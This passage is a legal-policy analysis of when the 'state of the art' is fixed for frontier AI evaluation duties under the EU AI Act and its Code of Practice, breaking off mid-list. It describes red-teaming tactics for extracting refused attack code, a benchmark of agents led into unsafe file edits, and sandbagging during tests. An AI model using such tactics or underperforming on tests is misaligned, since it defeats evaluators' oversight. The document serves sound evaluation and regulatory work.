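# Which Date Fixes the State of the Art for Frontier AI Model Evaluation Duties

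## The duty to evaluate and the dates that could govern it

Frontier AI model evaluations are structured tests that developers run on the most capable AI models to find out what a model can do, what it tends to do and what a determined user could make it do. The European Union's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) requires companies that put the most advanced models on the EU market to evaluate them with methods that reflect the state of the art.

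Evaluation methods change within months, but a model can stay in use for much longer. An evaluation that used the best tools available in spring may look inadequate by winter. Whoever judges it, whether an engineer, a regulator or a court after an accident, has to choose a governing date and ask which methods and what knowledge existed then.

### How developers test a model

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI that deals with the most capable models, lists acceptable evaluation methods. These include benchmarks, red-teaming and human uplift studies, which work quite differently from one another.

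A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, so that many models can take the same test. *Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 157 chains of office requests for AI agents, meaning models that can act through software tools. The agent works in a simulated company folder, where a simulated user first requests harmless edits and later slips in a risky one. The researchers judged the files rather than the agent's replies, and counted a failure only if the agent had left a file in a state they had defined beforehand as unsafe. Across nine models, the attack succeeded in 44.4 per cent of 1,403 judged cases, ranging from 20.5 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 92.9 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

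Red-teaming has no fixed procedure. A provider (the company that develops a model and places it on the market) might give a dozen security specialists two weeks to try to extract attack code that an unreleased model should refuse to write. The specialists rephrase the request, split it into harmless-looking parts, or pose as system administrators. The provider ends up with a list of the methods that worked and an assessment of how serious each one is. That list depends heavily on who the specialists are and which techniques they know that month.

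A human uplift study measures how much a model helps people. Suppose 200 volunteers without training in biology try to plan a laboratory procedure. Half may use only the internet, and the other half may also use the model. If 20 people in the first group and 35 in the second succeed, the uplift is 15 percentage points. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) sorts its advice on uplift studies and benchmarks into four stages: design, implementation, execution and documentation. The order matters for the governing date because a better method that appears during execution comes too late to be used in the design.

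A low score on any of these tests may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to bring it out. Elicitation is the work testers do to rule out the second explanation, for example by giving the model more computing time per question, better tools, more careful prompts or further training.

*Boiling the Frog* also shows on a small scale how much the set-up can matter. The researchers ran some models inside different harnesses, the software around a model that determines which tools it has and what information reaches it. In one harness, the attack success rate for GPT-5.3 fell to 3.8 per cent, but that harness also suppressed the agent's harmless work, so part of the improvement may come from the agent doing less of everything. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate moved only from 20.5 to 24.4 per cent when the researchers switched harness. Bisconti and colleagues write the system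 under test as S = (M, H, E), where M is the model, H the harness and E the environment in which it acts. The score belongs to S, so a better harness next year could produce a different result with an identical M and make last year's evaluation an underestimate.

Providers that sign the Code therefore commit to elicitation that is at least state of the art, with techniques that reduce both under-elicitation and the risk of sandbagging, in which a model underperforms because it detects a test. At a minimum, they have to match the elicitation skills of the relevant misusers and the tools that the model will have in expected use. Both the skills and the tools change over time. If a jailbreak spreads on a forum in the week after release, misusers can do more, and the governing date determines whether the provider should also have done more the week before.

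The Code also sets three criteria for rigour: internal validity (the result is accurate within the test setting), external validity (the result is a fair proxy for behaviour outside it) and reproducibility. External validity is the most likely to weaken over time. For example, a regulator learns little from a test of a model that could only chat once customers have connected the same model to email and a browser.

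Providers do not yet have a single protocol to follow for evaluating agents. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI testing bodies, issued a best-practice document in July 2026 that applies in part to agents, but it refers readers to at least four other publications for questions such as harness design and agent reliability. A provider looking for the state of the art on a particular day would have to read all of them.

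### Article 55 and the companies it binds

Article 55(1)(a) of the AI Act sets out the duty, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* on these models summarises as "Perform model evaluation using standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools". As part of this, the provider must conduct and document adversarial testing to identify and mitigate systemic risks, which are large-scale harms specific to the most capable models. Under the Code, these risks always include large-scale cyber-attacks, harmful manipulation of people, loss of human control over a model, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

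Article 55(1)(a) does not specify the date on which the tools must be state of the art, and lawyers can argue over which date the Act implies.

The duty applies to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training compute exceeds 10^25 floating point operations, and the European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold. The duty covers providers outside the EU if they place their models on the EU market, and it covers models released under an open-source licence. Companies that adapt someone else's model usually fall outside the duty, because the Commission treats them as providers only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the original training compute.

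The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the Code assumed that it would cover about 5 to 15 providers. In July 2025 they named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as models in scope. They also warned that the compute threshold might soon cover hundreds of models and asked the Commission to adjust it.

Under the Commission's guidance, a model is released in the legal sense, or "placed on the market", when it first becomes available in the Union by any route. This can include purely internal use if that use is essential to a service for others, so the legal release may come before any public launch. The guidance also addresses providers that cross the compute threshold but argue that their model poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the obligations apply from the moment the model met the threshold, which can be in the middle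 of training. The duty to evaluate may therefore bind a provider months before it has a finished model.

### What the Code of Practice settles and what it leaves open

Neither the Act nor the Commission's summary lists the tests that would satisfy Article 55. Most of the available detail is in the Code. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), independent experts prepared it as a voluntary tool, and the Commission and the AI Board, which brings together the member states, have confirmed that it is adequate for demonstrating compliance. A provider that does not sign may demonstrate compliance by other means but must convince the Commission that they suffice.

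Signing the Code protects a provider less than it may appear to. The Code's stated objectives, as published by the European Commission, include the caveat that "adherence to the Code does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance", so a provider could follow every measure and still be found in breach of the Act. The Commission's guidelines do not bind the courts either, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with final authority.

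The Code's glossary distinguishes best practice from state of the art. Best practice covers the methods that providers of these models accept as the best for assessing and mitigating systemic risks "at any given point in time". State of the art is "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes ...".

Only the definition of best practice mentions time, but the state of the art also changes because it has to stay ahead of best practice. A method becomes best practice gradually, as the handful of providers come to accept it, and this leaves traces in their published reports. A method can become part of the state of the art on the day a research group posts a paper on it, before any provider has tried it. For a provider that must meet "at least state-of-the-art" standards, most of the uncertainty lies in the gap between those two events, so the exact date matters more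 than it would under a best-practice standard.

Under the Code's recitals, a less advanced method is enough where it can conclusively rule out a systemic risk. This helps with a model that is plainly weak in some field, but much less at the frontier, where ruling anything out conclusively is hard.

### Seven candidate dates

Several days in a model's life could serve as the governing date. The table places them on a timeline for an invented model, with months counted from the start of training. The last column shows what the European Commission's Code ties to each day. The full assessment is the complete process of identifying, analysing and deciding on a model's systemic risks. The Model Report is the document in which the provider explains that assessment, and its reasons for accepting the risks, to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models.

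| Candidate date | Example | What evaluators have on that day | What the Code attaches to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | Month 0 | A plan and earlier models | No duty specific to this day; lighter tests follow at trigger points that the provider sets |
| End of training | Month 5 | A model ready for full testing | No separate duty |
| Release | Month 8 | The version that customers will get | Full assessment complete; Model Report due, with a short delay possible |
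| Later update | Month 11 | A changed model, or the same one with new tools | New full assessment before a material change reaches the market |
| Better method appears | Month 13 | An unchanged model and a stronger test | Possible ground for updating the Model Report |
| Incident | Month 15 | Evidence of actual harm | First report to the AI Office within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; possible ground for updating the Model Report |
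| Judgment | Month 46 | Every method published since, and knowledge of the outcome | Nothing |

Suppose that in month 7 the provider tests whether this model can break into computer networks, using 40 tasks and the best harness then available. The model solves 4 tasks, or 10 per cent, which is below the provider's own level of concern of 25 per cent. The provider releases the model. In month 13 a university group publishes a new harness, and with it the unchanged model solves 14 of the 40 tasks, or 35 per cent.

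If the release date governs, the evaluation passes because the provider used the best elicitation available and honestly obtained a result of 10 per cent. Judged by the methods of month 13, it fails because it missed most of what the model could do. A court in month 46 that applied everything known by then would find that the test had missed the danger by a wide margin.

Move the publication of the new harness to month 6, and the dispute shifts to the early dates. The provider would pass if the governing date were the end of training, and might well fail if it were the release. Nothing about the test itself has changed in any of these versions. (The legal question is whether the method was good enough, and the provider's 25 per cent line matters only because it shows what was at stake in the answer.)

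The candidate dates also differ in who controls them. A provider decides when to start training, release a model and update it. If the start of training fixed the state of the art, a company could lock in old methods by starting early. Outsiders decide when a better method appears, and a provider cannot plan for a method that has not been published. The date of a judgment depends on the court's calendar, which is unrelated to the quality of the evaluation.

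### Where enforcement stands in October 2026

The obligations have applied to newly released models since 2 August 2025. The Commission promised that, for the first year, it would treat signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith and work with them towards full compliance. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the obligations, including through fines. Models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

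*Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the Act, lists requests for information, access to models and recalls among the enforcement tools that became available in August 2026. Article 101 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, caps fines at 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, and allows them only for intentional or negligent conduct. That condition becomes important when a court reviews the provider's conduct after an incident.

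The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, restates in its recitals that the Commission has exclusive competence over general-purpose AI models. Providers therefore need not worry that 27 national regulators will disagree about the governing date.

The Commission has had its enforcement powers for only nine weeks. Its FAQ still describes them as future powers and contains no ruling on whether any provider's evaluation was adequate, so a provider should check the Commission's most recent decisions before relying on a precedent or the lack of one. The FAQ also leaves open how the Commission will treat an evaluation from the lenient first year if the model causes harm after that leniency ended.

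## Reading a legal duty for its date

Article 55, like some earlier legal duties, requires up-to-date methods without specifying a date. Builders, makers of medical devices, chemical plants and companies that hold personal data have all worked under changing standards, and legislators and courts have fixed the governing date for them in several ways. Four questions help to find the date in any such law.

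1. Does the duty attach to an act or to a state? Handing over a building is an act and has a date. Operating a plant is a state, and a duty attached to it can apply on every day that the plant runs.
2. Is the technical standard fixed or dynamic? A fixed reference names a document, for example the 2018 edition of a fire-safety standard. A dynamic reference, such as "state of the art", changes its content as technology advances, without any amendment of the law.
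3. Is there a renewal point, such as the expiry of a certificate or a periodic review?
4. Does a transition period give existing products or plants extra time?

A dynamic reference to the state of the art does not settle which date applies. If a law requires lifts to have state-of-the-art brakes, the standard will differ between 2020 and 2026. Whether a lift installed in 2020 must meet the 2026 standard depends on whether the law regulates installing lifts or operating them.

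### Fixed at one act: German building contracts

A German builder owes the client work that meets the generally recognised rules of technology, a standard that changes with what practitioners recognise. The rules that apply are those current at acceptance, the act by which the client takes over the finished work.

*Neues zum Baurecht 01/2018* (Franz, Koch and colleagues, 2018) summarises the leading case, decided by the Federal Court of Justice on 14 November 2017 (VII ZR 65/14). In March 2007 a client ordered three halls with sloping roofs. The contract specified roofs that could carry 80 kilograms of snow per square metre, in line with the 1975 edition of the German standard. Before the client accepted the halls, a newer edition raised the load to 139 kilograms. The builder kept to 80 and did not warn the client, who demanded stronger roofs and sued for an advance on the cost. The court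 held that the rules in force at acceptance governed, even though they had changed after the parties signed.

The court also decided who pays when the rules change, as a separate question from the date. A builder who learns of a change before acceptance must tell the client what it means for the project. The client can then order the new standard, usually at a higher price, or keep the old design and give up the right to complain about it. Because this builder had said nothing, the client could claim the advance, but the court deducted what it would have cost to build the stronger roofs in the first place.

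A fixed date also works against a builder when standards loosen. Leinemann Partner (2025), a law firm, describes a staircase whose bottom step was 6 millimetres lower than the standard in force at acceptance allowed. The staircase was defective even though a later edition of the standard would have permitted the deviation.

### Renewed at intervals: medical devices

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, an independent certification company, or "notified body", has to approve most higher-risk devices before sale. Its certificate lasts at most five years. To extend it, the manufacturer has to undergo a reassessment and submit a summary of what has changed, including changes in scientific and technical knowledge. The Regulation lists changes in test methods as an example.

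Suppose a pacemaker was certified in 2021 and has not changed since. In 2024 a laboratory publishes a better test for battery failure. The certificate remains valid, but the renewal in 2026 has to take the new test into account. The manufacturer knows years ahead when the device must meet the newer standard, and patients know that it can be at most five years behind.

A five-year interval would be far too long for AI models, but the mechanism does not depend on the interval's length. In December 2025 the Commission proposed dropping the five-year limit for devices and relying on periodic reviews instead.

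### Continuing: Kalkar and data protection

Germany's Atomic Energy Act allows authorities to license a nuclear plant only if the applicant takes every necessary precaution in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology. In December 1972 they granted a first partial permit for a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar, and the owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued. The case reached the Federal Constitutional Court, which had to decide whether parliament had left too much open in the law, and upheld it in *Kalkar Case 1* (1978).

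They compared three phrases that a legislator can use:

- "Generally recognised technical rules" lets an authority simply establish the majority opinion among practising technicians, but this lags behind new technology.
- "State of the art" needs neither general recognition nor confirmation in practice. It follows technology more closely, but authorities and courts find it harder to establish the facts.
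- "Existing scientific knowledge" goes a step further and demands still greater efforts to keep up.

The judges preferred open wording for nuclear safety because it provides "dynamic protection of fundamental rights", whereas rigid rules would hold back technology and safety. They added that the executive must assess and constantly adjust safety measures because it is better equipped to do so than parliament.

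This judgment gives considerable support to a lawyer arguing for a continuing duty on AI providers, but less than it first appears. The case concerned a licence, and the court gave the task of constant adjustment to the executive. It did not hold that a plant operator breaks the law on the day a scientist publishes a better safety method. The Federal Constitutional Court also limited the idea of dynamic protection in its 2021 climate ruling, holding that it is no argument against the need for legislation when the aim is to make future developments possible in the first place.

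Article 25(1) of the General Data Protection Regulation places a continuing duty directly on companies and anyone else who decides why and how to process personal data. They must take protective measures that reflect, among other things, the state of the art and the cost, both when they determine the means of processing and during the processing itself. A clinic that designed a patient portal in 2020 and still runs it in 2026 cannot rely on having chosen well in 2020 if a much better way of encrypting records has since become affordable. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, likewise describes the state of the art in its guidelines on the article as something to assess continuously.

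### Continuing with a limit: industrial permits and nuclear backfits

A continuing duty can be very expensive for someone who has already built a plant, and some laws limit how quickly the duty takes effect or how much it requires.

The EU's Industrial Emissions Directive of 2010 limits how quickly plants must adopt new techniques. The Commission periodically publishes conclusions on the best available techniques for an industry, such as glass-making or cement. National authorities then have four years to reconsider the permits of plants whose main activity the conclusions cover, update them where necessary and make sure the plants comply. If the conclusions for glass appear in March 2027, a glassworks has until March 2031 to comply. An authority can also set looser emission limits if a plant's location or technical characteristics would make the costs disproportionate to the environmental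 benefit. Because the four years run from an official publication, nobody has to argue about when a technique became part of the state of the art.

The US rule on nuclear backfitting, 10 CFR 50.109, limits when an existing plant must be changed to meet a new or altered regulatory requirement. In its long-standing form, the rule lets the Nuclear Regulatory Commission require such a change only if it would substantially increase overall protection and that increase justifies the cost for that plant. The cost test does not apply when the change is necessary to protect the public adequately or to make the plant comply with rules that already applied to it.

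Under the European rule, a plant has to adapt unless it qualifies for an exception, whereas under the American rule, the regulator has to justify each new demand. An AI provider and the Commission could similarly argue over whether a better test is worth running.

The comparison with AI evaluations is imperfect because both rules protect owners from having to tear out and replace equipment. Retesting an AI model takes staff time and computing power but doesn't change the model. The argument for a cost test is therefore weaker for evaluations than for any changes a provider has to make after seeing the results.

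### Putting the questions to Article 55

Article 55(1)(a) requires providers to "perform" model evaluation but sets no date for doing so. Article 55(1)(b) requires them to assess and mitigate systemic risks from the development, release or use of their models. The legislators could therefore specify stages of a model's life when they wanted to, but they specified none for evaluations.

Recital 114, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, comes closer to giving a date. Recitals are not binding on their own, but the Court of Justice uses them to interpret unclear articles. According to the European Commission's official copy of *Recital 114*, providers should perform the necessary evaluations of a model "in particular prior to its first placing on the market". They should also continuously assess and mitigate systemic risks, for example through post-market monitoring and suitable measures throughout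 the model's lifecycle.

The reference to the state of the art in Article 55(1)(a) is clearly dynamic. Recital 111, by contrast, calls training compute one indicator of a model's capabilities, judged by the state of the art on the day the Act entered into force. Article 55 sets no such date, but it also mentions standardised protocols, which could bring back something closer to a fixed reference. If European standards bodies adopt a harmonised standard for these evaluations, a provider that follows it will benefit from a presumption of compliance, and the standard will have an edition and a publication date.

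Neither Article 55(1)(a) nor the recital contains a renewal point. The recital's "continuously" describes a duty without intervals.

*General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (European Commission, 2024) describes a transition rule that gives providers of models released before 2 August 2025 until 2 August 2027 to comply. If the release date always fixed the state of the art, a provider that released a model in March 2024, before the Act was in force, could meet its 2027 deadline with the methods of March 2024. At least for these older models, a more sensible reading is that the provider must use the methods available when it carries out the evaluation.

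### The case for release

Supporters of the release date can point out that the first placing on the market is the only moment the recital mentions for evaluations. They can read its two sentences as dividing the provider's work into evaluation before release and monitoring afterwards. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 112* also notes in its annotations that the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. On this view, the law starts to regulate a research project when it is released.

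Legal certainty also counts against a duty that follows the state of the art from day to day. EU law requires rules that carry penalties to be clear enough for people to know their obligations in advance, and the fines here can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. In the invented example from the previous section, a university group published a stronger harness in month 13, five months after release. If the state of the art on every later day governed, that paper would have put the provider in breach overnight, though the provider had no part in it and could not have foreseen it.

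Using the release date also limits how much testing a provider must do. Suppose a provider has eight models on the market and tests each for the four risks that the Code always includes. If researchers published one better method per risk each month, keeping every result current would take 8 × 4 × 12 = 384 new evaluations a year. The provider's staff would then have less time to test the next model, which is probably more dangerous.

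The Code contains some support for this view. Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025), an unofficial copy maintained by one of the Code's vice-chairs, includes the rule that providers must apply a safety margin when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for improvements in capability after the assessment and for capabilities that evaluations missed. The drafters expected evaluations to become outdated and required providers to allow for this before release.

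These arguments have good answers. "In particular" means that release is the most important occasion for an evaluation, which implies there are others. The exclusion for research models affects only when the duties begin, and the Commission takes a different view even on that. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, under the Commission's guidelines the obligations start with the large pre-training run and extend to changes after release. The guidelines are non-binding, as the law firm Paul, Weiss notes in *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations* (2025), but the Commission also enforces the obligations.

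The burden would reach 384 evaluations only if every new method made every old result worthless. Under the Code's recitals, signatories need not duplicate assessments that are still appropriate to the model's risks. If a new method improves scores by a point or two and the model was far below the level of concern, the old result is still adequate.

Fair notice is the hardest objection to answer, because nobody currently announces when a method has become state of the art. Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026) observe in *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* that neither the Act nor the Code specifies when regulators should update their expectations in light of new evidence. They propose that the AI Office, supported by a panel of independent scientists, assess new measures and announce which ones count as state of the art. The Future Society (2026), a think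 tank that co-wrote the memo, also recommends a register of current state-of-the-art measures.

Such a register would make Article 55 work much like industrial permits. If it recorded the day each method qualified, providers would know when the expectation had changed, and the Commission could add a period for adopting the method. It would also settle disputes about papers posted the night before a release, since Eder and colleagues would count only measures that providers can feasibly adopt and others can independently check. Without a register, a provider has to work out these dates for itself, and the AI Office may disagree.

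### The case for a continuing duty

A 2025 Commission consultation paper, republished by the digital-policy group Open Future (2025), describes the Article 55 duties to assess and mitigate systemic risk as applying throughout the model's lifecycle. The Code's recitals call model evaluations "integral along the entire model lifecycle" and count development before and after release as part of that lifecycle.

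That wording does not prove that every evaluation must use the best available methods, because a provider can have a continuing duty to evaluate and a state-of-the-art duty that applies only on certain occasions. The Code takes this approach. Between full assessments, signatories run lighter tests, such as automated ones, that need not meet the Code's detailed quality requirements for evaluations.

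The argument from control is stronger. A builder hands over the building at acceptance and usually cannot see what the owner does with it. A provider that runs a model on its own servers can observe how people use it, add safeguards, restrict access or withdraw it at any time. It is more like the clinic with the patient portal, which data protection law requires to keep up with the state of the art.

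Control also lets the provider keep changing the model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) summarises the Commission's guidelines as treating all later development by the original provider as part of the same model's lifecycle, never as a new model. A provider could therefore release a model in September 2025, train it further for two years and still have only one "first placing on the market". If that date permanently fixed the state of the art, the methods of September 2025 would still be the standard for a model that had become far more capable. This is a serious problem for reading the recital as naming a single date, but it arises only when the model changes.

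The argument from control is weak for open-weight models, because anyone can download their parameters and the provider cannot recall those copies or add safeguards to them. The provider could still run a new evaluation and warn people about the result, but it would have far fewer ways to act on it.

A third argument rests on the Act's purpose. Systemic risks arise when people use a model, and according to recital 111, its full range of capabilities may become clearer after release. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces recital 97, under which models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the relevant obligations. If the duty to look for dangers ended at release, the Act would be weakest just when the evidence improves. Similarly, the Code's drafters wanted its provisions read in light of their purpose so that the text stays effective as AI develops.

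The duty's purpose does not resolve every objection, because a court will not fine a company for breaking a rule it could not have known about. The Act reduces this conflict by separating penalties from corrective action. Fines require intent or negligence, and both depend on what the provider knew or should have known at the time. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself, using the methods current when it does so, and request mitigation measures if it finds serious concerns. A model can therefore need new safeguards in 2027 even if its provider did nothing wrong in 2025.

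On balance, the release date should set the state of the art for the evaluation that supports the decision to release, and the continuing duty should determine how long the provider may rely on that evaluation. In the invented example, the provider met its duty at release because it used the best harness available. Once a stronger harness pushed the unchanged model's score above the provider's own level of concern, the provider could no longer cite the old score as evidence that the risk was acceptable or as a reason to leave the model unchanged.

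This reading is closer to data protection law, with its two moments, than to building law. It also follows the order of the recital, which puts evaluation before release and continuous assessment after it. The reading's weakness is that the Act does not say how quickly a provider must react. The Code partly fills this gap for signatories by having them update their reports and assessments after certain changes in circumstances. Product liability law, which applies once someone has suffered harm, has its own dates.

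### Whether "at any given point in time" matters

Only the Code's definition of best practice mentions time. A provider's lawyer might argue from this that the drafters may have meant best practice to change and the state of the art to stay as it was when the provider did its work.

The argument fails even on the Code's own terms, because the state of the art has to stay ahead of best practice, which keeps changing. The Code also applies the term to a document that providers have to renew, which would not work if the term were frozen on the day of first use. Each signatory must maintain a Framework that describes how it manages systemic risks, and must update it as appropriate so that it remains at least state of the art. Signatories must also review the Framework at least every 12 months, counted from the release of their model.

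The phrase "at any given point in time" means that best practice can change from one day to the next, but it does not identify which day counts for a particular evaluation. A provider held to best practice would face the same choice between the release date and a continuing duty.

The difference between the two terms matters more for evidence. A regulator can reconstruct what providers accepted as best practice in, say, May 2026, but no comparable group defines the forefront of research. The German judges identified this difficulty in 1978 when they warned that "state of the art" makes the facts harder to establish. A provider defending its methods years later will find it harder to show where the forefront was than what its competitors were doing.

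### Providers that did not sign the Code

Article 55 applies in full to a provider that has not signed the Code, such as Meta, which announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. When such a provider shows compliance through what the European Commission calls "alternative adequate means", it must also defend its choice of governing date.

A provider that has not signed the Code does not have the benefit of its glossary, its permission to run lighter tests between full assessments, its rule against needless duplication or its list of triggers. It has only the Act, which contains a dynamic standard and a recital about continuous assessment but no intervals. The provider might therefore be more exposed than a signatory, even if it expected more freedom, because only general principles such as proportionality and legal certainty limit its continuing duty.

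The Code may still influence how the Commission judges these providers. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, described it as a "minimum standard of practice" that may indicate the norms other countries come to expect. A non-signatory that evaluated its model only once, before release, would have to explain why it did less than its competitors had promised. It could argue that its model was less capable or that its monitoring after release was better, but it could hardly argue that nobody expected further evaluation.

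Such a provider can protect itself by putting the missing answers in writing. It can state that it judges each release evaluation by the methods available up to a set day before release, reviews every result after a fixed number of months, and does so sooner if a new method produces much higher scores. It should give reasons for each choice and send both to the AI Office before any dispute arises. The Commission might reject the interval as too long, but the provider would learn this in time to shorten it, and the document would help show that it had not been negligent.

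## Setting a cut-off date between training and release under EU rules

The Code requires signatories to test a model throughout its development and to meet several deadlines around its release. It does not set a cut-off date after which a provider stops adopting newly published methods for a given round of evaluation, so each provider has to derive one from those deadlines.

### Testing during training

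Measure 1.2 of the Code, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, sets the rules for the training period. Signatories run lighter evaluations at "trigger points", which they choose and justify beforehand. A trigger point can be a date, an amount of training compute, a stage of development or a change in the model's access to users, tools or computing power.

Suppose a provider tests when training compute reaches 10^24 floating point operations and again each time it doubles, and training ends at 1.6 × 10^25. It will test five times, but half of all the training will happen between the last two tests. The provider might therefore also test every two weeks.

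Appendix 3, which contains the Code's quality requirements for evaluations, does not apply to these lighter tests, so the provider does not have to use the best elicitation available or bring in outsiders. This makes sense while the model is still changing, since the results of a three-month uplift study of a half-trained model would be out of date when they arrived.

Critics therefore can't usually fault a training evaluation for missing a method that appeared the week before, but they can fault a provider that let several months pass between trigger points without giving a reason, whatever tests it ran. The provider must also respond to results. If an automated hacking test shows 2 solved tasks in one month and 12 in the next, then under the Code, the provider should test more broadly or deeply, and possibly run a full assessment. Signatories may also continue developing a model only while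 they judge its systemic risks acceptable, so a provider that ignored such a jump could breach the Code months before release.

Even a light test can be too old to be useful. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) lists four criteria for a suitable evaluation: realism, specificity to the risk, rigour and sensitivity to meaningful changes in performance. If every recent model gets full marks on a quiz, the quiz can't show that the next model is more dangerous, so it will never prompt the provider to look further.

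### Why release is the demanding date

Appendix 3 applies whenever a provider carries out a full assessment. This can happen during training if the lighter tests give reason for it, and the methods available that month then set the standard. Release is the only time a full assessment is always required.

A model's legal release can come before its official launch, whether or not the provider charges for the model, as the law firm Freshfields notes. A free public preview can therefore be the release, and a provider that counts back from its paid launch may set its cut-off several weeks too late.

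Measure 3.2 and Appendix 3 then require much more than a trigger-point test. The evaluations must be at least state of the art, and some testing must be open-ended so that testers can find behaviour they did not set out to measure. The provider must also draw on general research, such as literature reviews and expert interviews, when designing the tests. In practice, the cut-off date is often the day of the last literature search.

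The elicitation requirements can justify more than one cut-off. Adding a jailbreak that misusers have just adopted to an existing test may take an afternoon, while installing and debugging a benchmark that simulates a company network can take weeks. A provider could reasonably stop accepting new benchmarks a month before release and still accept new jailbreaks until the final week.

The provider must also test its safeguards with state-of-the-art techniques, including under attack, and consider how likely those safeguards are to become less effective. The teams need relevant expertise, enough access to the model, enough computing power to repeat runs, and engineers who can find software bugs or refusals that artificially lower scores. A provider that adopts the newest harness but has no time to check why it crashed on a third of the tasks has not met these requirements.

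Qualified independent evaluators must also test the model, with two exceptions. The first covers a provider that searched early and found no suitable evaluator, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. The second covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, and the provider must compare the two on lightweight benchmarks that are at least state of the art. If a benchmark is newer than the reference model, the provider has to run the reference model on it too, because the old scores come from a different test.

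The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 29 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* lists independent external evaluations among the subjects.

### The calendar before release

Suppose a provider plans to release a model on Monday 30 November 2026. The Code affects its calendar in four ways.

The provider must confirm its Framework, which means obtaining the required internal approvals, by the earlier of two deadlines. One is two weeks before release, here 16 November. The other is four weeks after the provider notifies the Commission that the model meets the conditions for systemic risk. Orrick notes that the notification may be due before training is complete, so the four-week deadline will usually fall first. The two-week deadline falls first only if the provider notifies the Commission less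 than six weeks before release.

Providers often approve their Frameworks months before they test the finished model. If a provider commits to a particular harness by name, that commitment may be out of date by the time of testing. A rule for choosing methods and setting the date after which no more are added is more durable. The Framework is a natural place for this rule because the AI Office receives an unredacted copy.

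The evaluation period must give teams time to design or adapt the evaluations, debug them, run them and analyse the results. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods, but this is not a fixed minimum. The right length depends partly on how novel the method is. If the provider keeps the last week before release for its risk decision, 20 business days of testing run from 26 October to 20 November.

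External evaluators need adequate time too. The Code's example of an early search is a public call open for 20 business days. If the provider starts the search only when it needs the evaluators, the call and the testing together take 40 business days, and the call has to open on 28 September.

**The Model Report.** The AI Office must have access to the Model Report by the day of release.

A signatory may deliver the report up to 15 business days late, here by 21 December, if the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith and the signatory supplies an interim report without delay. The interim report contains the detailed justification for accepting the risks, the safety margins, the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail, an account of the decision to proceed, and any material changes to the wider risk landscape.

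A provider must complete the full assessment, including all evaluations, and judge the risks acceptable before release. The detailed evaluation results and the external evaluators' reports can come later. Those 15 days are for writing, so a provider can't use them to run a new method and then decide whether the risks are acceptable.

### Three places to put the cut-off

If a research group publishes a stronger harness for hacking tests shortly before a model's release, the provider's duty depends on the cut-off date.

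| The harness appears on | Cut-off on the day testing begins (26 October) | Cut-off on the day of release (30 November) | Day of release, subject to feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 October | Use it | Use it | Use it |
| 9 November | Leave it out | Use it | Use it if the team can make it work in the time left |
| 26 November | Leave it out | Use it or postpone the release | Leave it out of the testing, but allow for it in the risk decision |

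A cut-off on the day testing begins is the easiest to apply. Everyone knows the list of methods before the first run, and the team can't drop a harness halfway through because it gives an unwelcome score. But the provider could start testing early to avoid a method it knows is coming. The list also gets older if the release is delayed. If testing begins on 26 October and the release slips from 30 November to 15 February, the list will be 16 weeks old at release.

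A cut-off on the day of release fits the Code's wording best, since the Code demands evaluations that are "at least state-of-the-art" and makes no exception for recent publications. It fails in the last row of the table, where the harness of 26 November appears on a Thursday and the release is on the following Monday, leaving one full working day. The Court of Justice recognises a general principle of EU law that nobody is obliged to do the impossible. The provider could postpone the release, but new methods might keep appearing and prevent it from ever releasing anything.

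Rushing the new harness into use would also breach the Code's quality requirements. Appendix 3 links the time for an evaluation to the method's novelty, so the newest methods need the most time. The same appendix can't sensibly require providers to use a method published yesterday and also to take the weeks needed to use it competently. This is the best textual argument for the feasibility rule, under which the provider must use whatever is available and can be used competently by the day of release.

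One weakness of relying on feasibility is that the provider sets the release date, so it can make a method infeasible by scheduling the launch too soon. Mougan and colleagues, some of whom work at the AI Office but wrote in a personal capacity, would weigh the burden of an evaluation partly by how far the provider's constraints are self-inflicted. A provider that has promised investors a November launch has a commercial reason for its deadline, but that reason should count for little if two more weeks of testing might reveal a serious danger.

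How much a delay is worth depends on what the late method could change. Mougan and colleagues propose testing in tiers, starting with cheap methods and moving to costlier ones if the results are inconclusive or suggest higher risk. They illustrate this with three tests of a model's ability to find and exploit software vulnerabilities:

- HonestCyberEval shows the model the code segments that contain planted flaws. It is cheap, and a model that fails even with this help is unlikely to succeed in real conditions. Success is only a weak sign of danger.
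- BountyBench comes closer to the conditions in which security experts work and covers more of the attack process, but takes more effort to set up.
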